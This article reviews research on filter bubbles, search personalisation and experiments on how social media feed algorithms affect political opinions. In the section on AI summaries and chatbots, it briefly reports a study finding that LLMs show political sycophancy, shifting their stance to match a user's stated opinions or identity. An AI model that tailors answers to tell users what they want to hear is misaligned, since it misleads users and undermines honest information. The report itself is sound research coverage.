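The last statement distinguishes a filter bubble from an echo chamber, a setting in which people mostly encounter views like their own, whatever the cause. Someone who reads only one party's newspaper is in an echo chamber, even though no algorithm chose it for them.

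### Do search results depend on politics?

Two identical searches can return different results for reasons unrelated to the searcher. The search engine may have updated its index in between, its data centres may be slightly out of sync, or it may be testing a new ranking on some users. The previous search can also affect the results. When researchers in Boston searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google added results about the chain in Hawaii.

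*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, controlled for these sources of noise. It found that personalisation changed 11.7% of results for 200 Google users and 15.8% for 100 Bing users. Results varied most for searches about politics, news and local businesses, and varied more near the bottom of the page than at the top.

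To find the cause, the researchers created accounts that differed in one respect at a time and ran 120 searches from them. They found no measurable effect from the accounts' past searches, clicks or browsing, only from location and being logged in. But the artificial accounts may have had too little history for Google to use, whereas real users have years of it.

*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) reports a longer test, which used 150 bots in 25 American cities from October 2020 to February 2021. Each city had two Democratic bots, two Republican bots and two with no party. The partisan bots visited their side's websites and searched for its favourite phrases every day, and then all the bots entered the same election-related queries.

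On average, two bots shared about six of eight results. Google favoured sites a bot had visited before, even though none of the bots had logged in. Yet the results of Democratic and Republican bots did not differ in slant. The sites that benefited were mostly popular and fairly centrist, while strongly partisan sites ranked too low for a small boost to bring them onto the first page.

A bot's city affected its results more than its politics did. Bots in Democratic cities got more liberal results than bots in Republican cities, mainly because Google showed local news sites. A conservative in a Democratic city would therefore see somewhat more liberal results than a conservative in a Republican city. This personalisation has a political effect, but it is closer to reading the local paper than to Pariser's private universe.

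Tests with real people had similar results. Robertson and colleagues found little evidence of a filter bubble in the study of 187 people's browsers mentioned in the previous section. For *Assessing Recommendation Diversity in Search Results* (Bruns, Angus and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 Australians installed a browser plugin that ran preset searches for ten months and collected almost 42 million results. In October 2021, results for "Scott Morrison", then the prime minister, had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same results in the same order. Results for "vaccine" did vary, because Google listed nearby vaccination centres.

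The Australian test used only general search terms. The plugin's searches went into the volunteers' own search histories, so the researchers could not ethically include searches for Covid conspiracy theories, where a filter bubble would matter most.

Studies of Google News also found little evidence of filter bubbles. Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, created artificial German users with different personas and interests and found only small effects on the variety of news they got. The larger problem was that Google News showed every profile too much from certain outlets and too little from others with many readers. Nechushtai and Lewis (2019) asked 168 Americans to look up Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on Google News and found that people with different politics got very similar stories.

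### What Google shows and what people click

In all these tests, people or bots typed the same words, whereas people ordinarily choose their own. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded which pages Google showed to several hundred volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 American elections, which results they clicked, and which news sites they visited by any route. The researchers scored each site from −1 (only Democrats shared it) to +1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the gap in scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

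| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, each side's reading was much more partisan than its search results. The gap between the two sides in what Google showed them was about the size of the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, while the gap in what they visited was about the size of the difference between Fox News and Breitbart.

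Even the top row probably overstates Google's role, because differences in the two sides' queries, age and other characteristics explained most of the small gap in what Google showed them.

The wording of a query can narrow the results even without personalisation. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments, with 9,906 participants, on how people's beliefs affect the words they type. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful is a little more likely to search for "caffeine health risks" than for "caffeine health benefits". Across six topics, between 9% and 34% of search terms leaned one way, and their direction correlated weakly but consistently with the searcher's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

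The researchers assigned search terms at random to see how much the wording matters. People who googled "Nuclear energy is good" were 1.39 standard deviations more favourable to it afterwards than people who googled "Nuclear energy is bad". The difference for predictions about crime was 0.29 standard deviations. Answers from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, produced a gap of about half a standard deviation on both topics, even though they mentioned the opposing view.

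These effects are larger than those in ordinary searches, because most people's search terms are less lopsided. When participants searched about caffeine in their own words, a one-point difference in belief beforehand predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, compared with 0.55 points when everyone used the same balanced term. Few people said they were trying to confirm what they already thought (5% to 11% in the experiments that asked), and a second search did not help.

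Changing the software worked better. When a custom search engine secretly mixed in results for a balanced query, people's beliefs shifted more, and they found the results just as useful and relevant. But Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine for many of the experiments because people don't hold strong views on it, so a voter looking up a candidate they hate may be less likely to change their mind.

### AI summaries and chatbots

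The wording of a search now also affects whether Google shows an AI summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Summaries appeared above the results for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, but for only 9.5% of the others. Across all political searches, the figure was 7.5%. Nearly 30% of the sites that the summaries cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so people who type questions may get their facts from different sites than people who type keywords.

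The researchers ran every search from one part of the United States in a browser with no history, so their results cannot show whether Google adjusts its summaries to the reader. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five AI search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that they cited different sources and framed the answer to the same query differently. Two neighbours could therefore get different accounts of a strike because one uses Google and the other a chatbot, even if neither system had any data about them.

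Chatbots could come closer to what Pariser feared, because users tell them so much. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers separately tested the effect of users stating an opinion and of users giving only an identity, from which a model must infer their beliefs before it can adapt to them. They found that a model's political stance can shift with what users reveal about themselves. If a chatbot also remembers earlier conversations, its user may not notice that an offhand remark from months ago still affects the answers.

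### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

On social media, people's choices about whom to follow may also narrow what they read. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, the Facebook researchers whose slant scores are described in the first section, tried to separate the possible causes. They looked at links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, over six months in 2014 and early 2015, and measured how much came from the opposing political side at each stage.

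If people had got their news from random Facebook users, about 45% of what liberals saw and 40% of what conservatives saw would have come from the other political side. Their friends shared much less news from the other side, especially liberals' friends. Ranking then made liberals 8% less likely to see a story from the other side than one from their own, and conservatives 5% less likely. Once a story appeared on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it came from the other side, and conservatives 17% less likely. The last two rows of the table apply these percentages in turn.

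| Share of hard news from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Random users' links | 45% | 40% |
| Friends' links | 24% | 35% |
| Links left after ranking | about 23% | about 34% |
| Links clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

Facebook's researchers concluded that individual choice mattered more than ranking, which was clearly true for conservatives. For liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking, and only the choice of friends mattered far more than either.

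The sample drew heavy criticism. Fewer than one in ten users had stated their politics on their profiles, and those who did may well choose friends and links differently from other users. Haim and colleagues note that Pariser, among others, objected to relying on people's own political labels. Quartz pointed out that the researchers worked for the company they were studying.

Ranking and choice are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Facebook ranked posts partly by predicting clicks, so a person's past choices affected the ranking, and the ranking affected which posts the person had a chance to click. Facebook also suggested friends, which could affect whose posts a person saw. Small reductions might add up to more than 5% or 8% over a few years, which six months of data would not show.

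González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) later studied political news on Facebook around the 2020 election, using aggregated data on 208 million American users. They measured segregation by comparing the audiences of the stories each side saw. For example, if conservatives saw stories whose audiences were on average 80% conservative, and liberals saw stories whose audiences were on average 30% conservative, the index would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An index of zero would mean the two sides saw the same mix.

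Segregation was high among the posts available to people, higher among the posts Facebook showed them, and higher still among those they reacted to. Pages and groups contributed more to it than friends did. A large set of news sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no equivalent on the left. Most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false circulated among that audience.

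This is more segregation than the 2015 study found. Part of the difference arises because González-Bailón and colleagues scored individual stories as well as whole sites, and liberals and conservatives may share different articles from the same newspaper. Facebook had also changed between the two studies. Segregation was higher among the posts people were shown than among those available to them, but this does not prove that ranking separated people against their wishes, because Facebook ranked posts using what they had clicked, joined and followed.

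### Would people choose differently without the recommendations?

To separate people's own choices from the effect of recommendations, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without the algorithm. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) approximated this on YouTube with "counterfactual bots". Several bots first watched the same videos as a real person, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same history for each. One bot then kept copying the person's viewing, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion.

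The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did. The difference was largest for people who had watched the most partisan videos. In another test, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The suggestions beside the video lost their partisan lean after about 30 videos, while the home page adapted more slowly.

These results seem to contradict earlier studies with sock puppets. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 of them on videos with a given political leaning, and YouTube then recommended videos that matched that leaning. For right-leaning accounts, the match grew stronger as the accounts kept following the recommendations. Videos from channels that promote extremism or conspiracy theories made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but more than a third of the accounts came across at least one.

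Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose 60% of YouTube's recommendations to a conservative viewer are right-leaning, compared with 30% for a new visitor. A sock puppet study would find that the recommendations follow the viewer's politics. If 80% of the videos the same viewer would choose if left alone are right-leaning, a study using counterfactual bots would find that the recommendations make the viewer's diet more moderate. The second comparison is more useful for determining whether the algorithm or the person causes the narrowing. But the histories that the bots copied already included years of YouTube's recommendations, and the method cannot remove their influence on the person's tastes.

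TikTok gives users less choice, since its main feed starts playing videos before the user has chosen any. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts through American internet connections in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account first searched for its assigned topic and watched, liked and bookmarked at least 25 matching videos. The accounts then spent about an hour a day on the main feed for up to 15 days, skipping any video that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided did not suit them.

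The results depended on the topic. Thirty-two of the accounts started with a single polarising subject, eight for each, and they also watched cooking videos when TikTok offered them. The numbers of videos they got on their starting subject were very different:

| Starting subject | Videos TikTok showed on it |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

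Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of accounts interested in climate change and vaccines, and they outnumbered flat-earth videos after about five days in the feeds of accounts interested in the flat earth. But in the feeds of accounts interested in politics, the share of political videos grew quickly after the first day to around 60% to 80%. Left-leaning accounts got mostly left-leaning videos and right-leaning accounts got mostly right-leaning ones, with an occasional video from the other side. Neither group's feeds became noticeably more one-sided over time.

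A day of one-sided viewing was enough to produce a one-sided political feed, and the feed stayed one-sided through fifteen more days of the same behaviour. This is the clearest case here of personalisation that follows people's politics. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm caused the narrowing, because the accounts liked every video from their own side and skipped every video from the other. A real person might watch an opponent's video out of curiosity or irritation, and TikTok would probably respond to that too.

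Four more accounts liked political videos from both sides. TikTok showed them many more videos from the left than from the right, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days. Pecher and colleagues suggest that news events may explain it, because those accounts ran in January 2026, the month of the Minneapolis shootings. Four accounts are also too few to show much about how TikTok treats people with mixed views.

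### The people an average can hide

A study that reports only average exposure can miss a small group of people who get no political news from the other side. If 95 people in a group of 100 get 40% of their political news from the other side and the remaining five get none, the average is 38%, which would suggest almost no isolation. On a platform with 200 million users, 5% would be ten million people.

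Facebook feeds vary widely in how much of their content comes from like-minded sources. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American user got about half of all content from such sources, but roughly one user in five got more than three quarters, and a similar share got less than a quarter.

The most extreme material has an even smaller audience. In the 2020 data on Google users, Robertson and colleagues found that 12% of participants made 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites. In search results, 7% of participants made 90% of the clicks on such sites, and 25% saw 90% of the links to them. Visits were most concentrated among older people who identified as strong Republicans. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 Americans on YouTube and found that 0.6% of them accounted for about 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most of these viewers already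 subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites, so YouTube's recommendations had rarely introduced them to the material.

Studies of volunteers can easily miss such people. Robertson and colleagues recorded the search results of 276 people in 2018. If 1% of the population were completely isolated, a sample of that size would include about three of them. It might include none, since people who distrust universities and the mainstream press are probably less willing to install researchers' software.

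An average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* tested an interface that let people see and adjust the political interests that a news recommender had inferred about them. Most used it to get less extreme news, but some chose more extreme news. Many of those who moved from one end of the political spectrum to the centre then had a narrower range of political views in their feed. Whether their bubble shrank depends on whether it is measured by how extreme or how varied their news was.

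The variety of content people see is the better measure of Pariser's claim, and most of the evidence on variety is about how much personalisation affects it. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, finds more support for personalisation narrowing or changing what people see than for it shutting them in completely.

### Seeing opponents without hearing their case

Many of these studies count a post as coming from the other side if it links to a site that the other side usually shares. They may therefore count a Fox News story that a liberal posted to mock it, in which case the reader sees a conservative source together with a caption dismissing it.

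Political content from the other side often reaches people as an attack or with a negative comment attached. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) studied 1.5 million American Twitter users and found that those who followed politicians, pundits and news outlets shared far more posts from their own side than from the other. When they did share posts from the other side, they tended to add a negative comment. In the TikTok study by Ibrahim and colleagues, many of the extra Republican videos shown to Democratic accounts attacked Democrats rather than explaining Republican policies.

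A left-leaning user might see ten posts about a tax bill. Six argue against it, three show clips of Republican senators with mocking captions, and one gives an economist's argument for it. Researchers would find that 40% of the posts expose the user to the other side if they count whose words appear, but only 10% if they count posts that make the other side's case. A user with such a feed would see many Republican statements without learning much about why people agree with them.

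## Do personalised feeds change political opinions?

Most experiments that changed people's feeds for a few weeks or months found little or no effect on their political opinions. The main exception was an experiment on X in 2023, in which people who switched to the algorithmic feed became slightly more conservative on several issues then in the news. Another experiment on X changed how people felt about the opposing party by moving hostile posts up or down in their feeds.

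Experimenters assign feeds at random and survey people afterwards, because feeds adapt to their users' opinions. A conservative would probably get a conservative feed even if feeds never changed anyone's mind, so comparing people who already have different feeds can't settle the question. Experimenters usually ask about issues and candidates, and about affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Opinions and feelings can change separately, so a Republican who comes to care more about immigration may dislike Democrats no more than before.

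### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta researchers jointly ran experiments around the 2020 US election. Meta invited adult American users to take part through notices at the top of their feeds. The team changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants from 24 September to 23 December, which covered the vote and the dispute over its result. Three of the experiments changed what the feed showed, each with about 23,000 participants on Facebook. One of these also had about 21,000 participants on Instagram.

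Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced participants' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Time spent on Facebook fell by 21%, according to Dean Eckles, a former Facebook researcher (*New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, 2023). Facebook users saw more political content and less uncivil content. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The switch did not significantly change issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. Some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, so they still saw algorithmic feeds.

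*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that removed all reshared posts from participants' feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their opinions did not detectably change. They did know less about recent events, but the paper is cautious about whether this would hold for Facebook users in general.

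*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the worry about filter bubbles more directly. The study compared the ordinary feed, among 23,377 users, with one that demoted all posts, political or not, from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. The demotion was the strongest that would not leave some people with a nearly empty feed. The table shows how each of the three changes affected the mix of sources on Facebook.

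| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The chronological feed and the one without reshares showed slightly less content from both like-minded and opposing sources. Demoting like-minded sources changed the balance much more, but sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than opposing sources did. Participants saw about 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, but they partly made up for this by being more likely to react to the ones they saw.

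Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. They also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, and found no significant effect in any of them.

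Smaller effects could still exist. Before seeing the results, Eckles predicted that none of the changes would move attitudes by more than 0.02 standard deviations, and he expected the experiments to have trouble detecting anything that small, even with 23,000 people. One of the few effects he noted as statistically significant was that the chronological feed lowered knowledge of the news by 0.035 standard deviations in the unweighted sample.

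Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why opinions did not change. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and news made up a similar share, though the two categories may overlap. People also get information from television, friends and other websites, and few change their minds in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have a larger effect. Three months of a different feed could not undo any effects that years of Facebook use might already have had.

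*What can we learn from the first studies*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, argues that the null results are unsurprising because surveys of stable attitudes rarely detect the effects of short-term changes to a product. It also objects to using the chronological feed as a baseline, because on Facebook that feed includes posts from groups and pages. A feed of only friends' own posts would probably perform very differently.

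### The emergency measures

Meta's temporary "break glass" measures, described earlier, changed Facebook's ordinary ranking while the experiments ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 such changes and that the paper on chronological feeds did not report them. That paper had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which made Facebook's algorithm seem to protect users from misinformation.

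Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset to track views of more than a thousand news sources. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021. The ranked feed contained about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had already cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, the usual ranking would have shown roughly 78, which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer.

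The true figure could be higher or lower. The measures affected only part of the experiment, because it began almost six weeks before the election. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. The election may have brought a surge of false stories that partly hid the effect of the measures.

The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Two academics from the project later defended the collaboration more broadly in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), where they rejected the charge that researchers had given Meta control over how to code the variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the project relied on Meta's classifiers, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

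The project's record on independence from Meta is mixed. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis, took no money from Meta, and published their plans before they had the data, and Meta could not block the results. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

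The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the findings about opinions. People with chronological feeds saw a very different mix of posts from people with ranked feeds, whatever the reason for the difference, yet the two groups' opinions did not diverge. However, the experiments compared the chronological feed partly with an emergency version of Facebook, so their results are weaker evidence about the ordinary version.

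### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Participants in the 2020 experiments had already been using Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm, often for years, so the experiment with chronological feeds could test only the effect of removing it. Because X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off, without the company's help.

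The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, including 1,206 who had started on the chronological feed.

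| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put Republican issues first | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

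The Republican issues in the first row included inflation, immigration and crime. In every row, people who switched the algorithm on ended up well above those who kept the chronological feed, and close to or above those who had used the algorithm throughout. People who switched it off changed little.

The researchers also combined all their questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

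Switching off had no detectable effect, and a small sample does not explain this, since about three times as many people took part in that comparison. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a move of 0.12 back to the left. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

The researchers collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred participants who installed a browser extension. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both, at 32% and 33%. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feeds and 11.3% of the algorithmic ones. For posts from political activists, the shares were 21.5% and 27.3%.

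The average algorithmic feed therefore still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. The shift in opinion also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the conservative share of the political posts they saw rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. For Democrats, that share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their views barely changed. The number of conservative posts alone cannot easily explain this pattern. Replacing newspapers with activists may have mattered more, or Republicans and independents may have been more inclined to agree with the conservative posts they saw.

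### Why turning it off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some users who see conservative activists' posts in the algorithmic feed start following those activists, so they keep seeing their posts in the chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off.

The data on which accounts people followed fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, and conservative activists in particular, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. The researchers then looked at what these people's chronological feeds contained, or would have contained if they had used them. Conservative accounts' share of the posts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, an increase of 60%. Switching the algorithm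 off had no comparable effect on whom people followed.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names, and 556 of these had started on the chronological feed. In that group, the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the share following any conservative account amounts to about ten people. Opinions can also last after people stop seeing the posts that produced them. If the feed persuaded someone in June that the case against Trump was political, they could still believe it in September without continuing to read activists' posts.

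The researchers also warn that people who choose different settings may differ in other ways. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the two groups to match on these characteristics did not change the result, but a survey cannot measure every difference. For example, people who like to control what they see might choose a chronological feed and also react more strongly when they lose it. If so, the algorithm would still have changed this group's opinions, but it might not have the same effect on typical users.

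Non-compliance is a smaller worry. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and browser extension data showed 89% on the right setting. Participants who didn't keep to their feed would have made the groups more alike, so the effect on those who did is probably slightly larger than the measured effect. People who had to switch feeds were also a little more likely to leave the study (22.7% against 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest this did not produce the result.

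The findings come from one platform, X, during one summer about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. X has changed its ranking many times since, and could have changed it during the experiment without telling anyone.

### What 0.12 standard deviations means in people

Suppose views on an issue form a bell curve from most liberal to most conservative. Someone in the middle is more conservative than 50% of people. If that person moves 0.12 standard deviations to the right, they become more conservative than about 55% of the original group.

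On a yes-or-no question, the same move would raise the number of people who agree with a conservative statement from 50 in 100 to about 55, or from 20 in 100 to between 23 and 24. Based on the 95% interval, the true increase on the evenly split question could plausibly be anywhere from 2 people in 100 to 8.

An average shift in the index also does not show whether everyone's opinions moved slightly or a few people's changed a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that a shift of 0.12 s.d. is 0.18 points. Every user could have moved by 0.18 points, or 18 in 100 by one point, or 6 in 100 by three points, with the rest not moving in the last two cases.

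The effect of 0.12 s.d. is below the 0.2 that psychologists usually call small, but it is quite large for seven weeks of a changed setting in an app that people already used. It shouldn't be generalised to all of X's American users, because most of them already had the algorithm on, and Gauthier and colleagues expect weaker effects on people who open X only occasionally.

### Changing one part of a feed

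Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much politics people see, how hostile it is and who wrote it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the hostility. They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. For ten days, an LLM checked posts for hostility towards the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and the extension moved those posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'.

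Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Piccardi and colleagues compared its size to about three years of ordinary change in Americans' feelings towards the other party, but they did not show that it lasted nearly that long.

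This is good evidence that ranking can change affective polarisation. It came from real feeds and did not depend on X's cooperation, and opposite changes to the ranking had opposite effects. But a user can come to dislike Democrats more without changing their views on policies such as taxes or immigration.

Slanted recommendations had much weaker effects in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total, they gave some participants balanced recommendations and others one-sided ones. The recommendations affected which videos people chose to watch, but had little consistent effect on their policy views.

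The site gave the researchers control that no real platform would have allowed, but participants knew they were in a study and used the site only briefly. The experiments are good evidence that a single session of one-sided videos does not radicalise ordinary viewers. They cannot show what a year of such sessions would do, and the researchers concluded that academic experiments of a practical size may miss small effects.

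### Hearing from the other side

If one-sided feeds make people more partisan, adding the other side's views might make them less so. For the experiment in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy invited about 37,500 American Facebook users in 2018. Levy offered some of them up to four liberal outlets to follow, and others up to four conservative ones. About half of those who got an offer accepted it. About 17,600 people completed a second survey roughly two months later.

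Following the outlets changed which news sites people visited. People offered opposing outlets had slightly lower affective polarisation than people offered outlets from their own side, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but their opinions on political issues did not change. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from the opposing outlets they had followed, which weakened the effect of following them.

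An earlier experiment on Twitter seemed to show the reverse. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random group money to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted politicians, organisations and opinion leaders from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views, by 0.11 to 0.59 standard deviations depending on how closely they paid attention. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant, according to the science news site Inverse.

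The higher figure is less reliable because it applies to the few people who read the account's posts most carefully. It is still surprising that reading liberals for a month made Republicans more conservative. One possible reason is that the account showed them posts from party leaders and campaigners, whereas Levy offered news outlets. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes this difference between the two experiments. An argument from a disliked politician may provoke a reader who would have accepted the same facts from a newspaper.

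The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Levy found an effect on feelings towards the other party but none on policy positions, which are what Bail and colleagues measured. Levy's result offers some encouragement for platforms trying to reduce hostility, but an average effect of 0.03 s.d. is tiny, and the Twitter experiment is a reason to test a change to the feed before applying it to everyone.

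### Giving up Facebook

Some researchers have paid people to leave a platform altogether. These deactivation studies test the effects of much more than ranking, since people also lose their friends' posts, groups, advertisements and arguments. But if a feed strongly affected its users' opinions from week to week, one might expect those opinions to change when they left.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with about 1,700 Facebook users in the month before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarisation. This was mainly because their views on policy were less polarised, and their feelings towards the two parties did not clearly change. They also knew less about the news.

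A much larger study in 2020 did not repeat this result. Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random group on each platform to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Deactivation had close to zero effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, turnout and views of the candidates. People who deactivated their accounts took part in politics less, mostly because they took part less online.

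One result from that study points in the same direction as the experiment on X. People who left Facebook scored 0.026 units lower on a measure of net votes for Trump. Taken alone, the difference would be statistically significant by the usual test. But the researchers had examined many outcomes, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the limit they had set in advance (0.076 against 0.05). The result is therefore only a hint, though Gentzkow called the effect "not tiny", according to Nieman Lab.

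Outside the United States, leaving Facebook has not reliably reduced polarisation either. In Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, people who left for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide became more hostile to other ethnic groups, perhaps because they then talked mostly to members of their own group. For *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) offered 1,117 of 2,246 French users €80 each to stay off Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. This had almost no effect on how they felt about parties, ideological groups or immigrants.

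Many participants in France may not have stayed off Facebook. Only a little over a third of those who had agreed to leave said midway through that they had not checked it at all, although some may have misunderstood the question. When Arceneaux and colleagues combined their results with those of the earlier studies, the average effect on polarisation was about zero. Leaving Facebook lowered political knowledge by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. These studies give better evidence that Facebook informs people about politics than that it polarises them.

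### Can the findings be reconciled?

The experiments on Facebook and X agree where they tested the same thing. On both platforms, people who had been using the algorithm and then lost it did not detectably change their opinions. Switching feeds left affective polarisation unchanged on X, as it had on Facebook and Instagram. The results appear to conflict because the X experiment also switched the algorithm on, which the 2020 experiments did not do.

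Some of the difference may also come from what people use each platform for. Political posts made up about half of the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X, compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020. The two teams defined political posts differently, so the comparison is approximate, but X feeds clearly had a larger share of political posts for a change in ranking to affect. Timing may also have mattered. The investigations into Trump were recent news in the summer of 2023, and people could still form opinions about them, whereas most American voters already had firm opinions about Trump and Biden by October 2020.

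The choice of questions could also lead an experiment to find no polarisation even though opinions had shifted. Many polarisation measures count how closely people's opinions match their own party's. If a feed moved everyone a little to the right, Republicans would match their party slightly better and Democrats slightly worse, so the average would hardly change. On X, the shift seems to have come from only one side of politics, so this is at most part of the explanation there.

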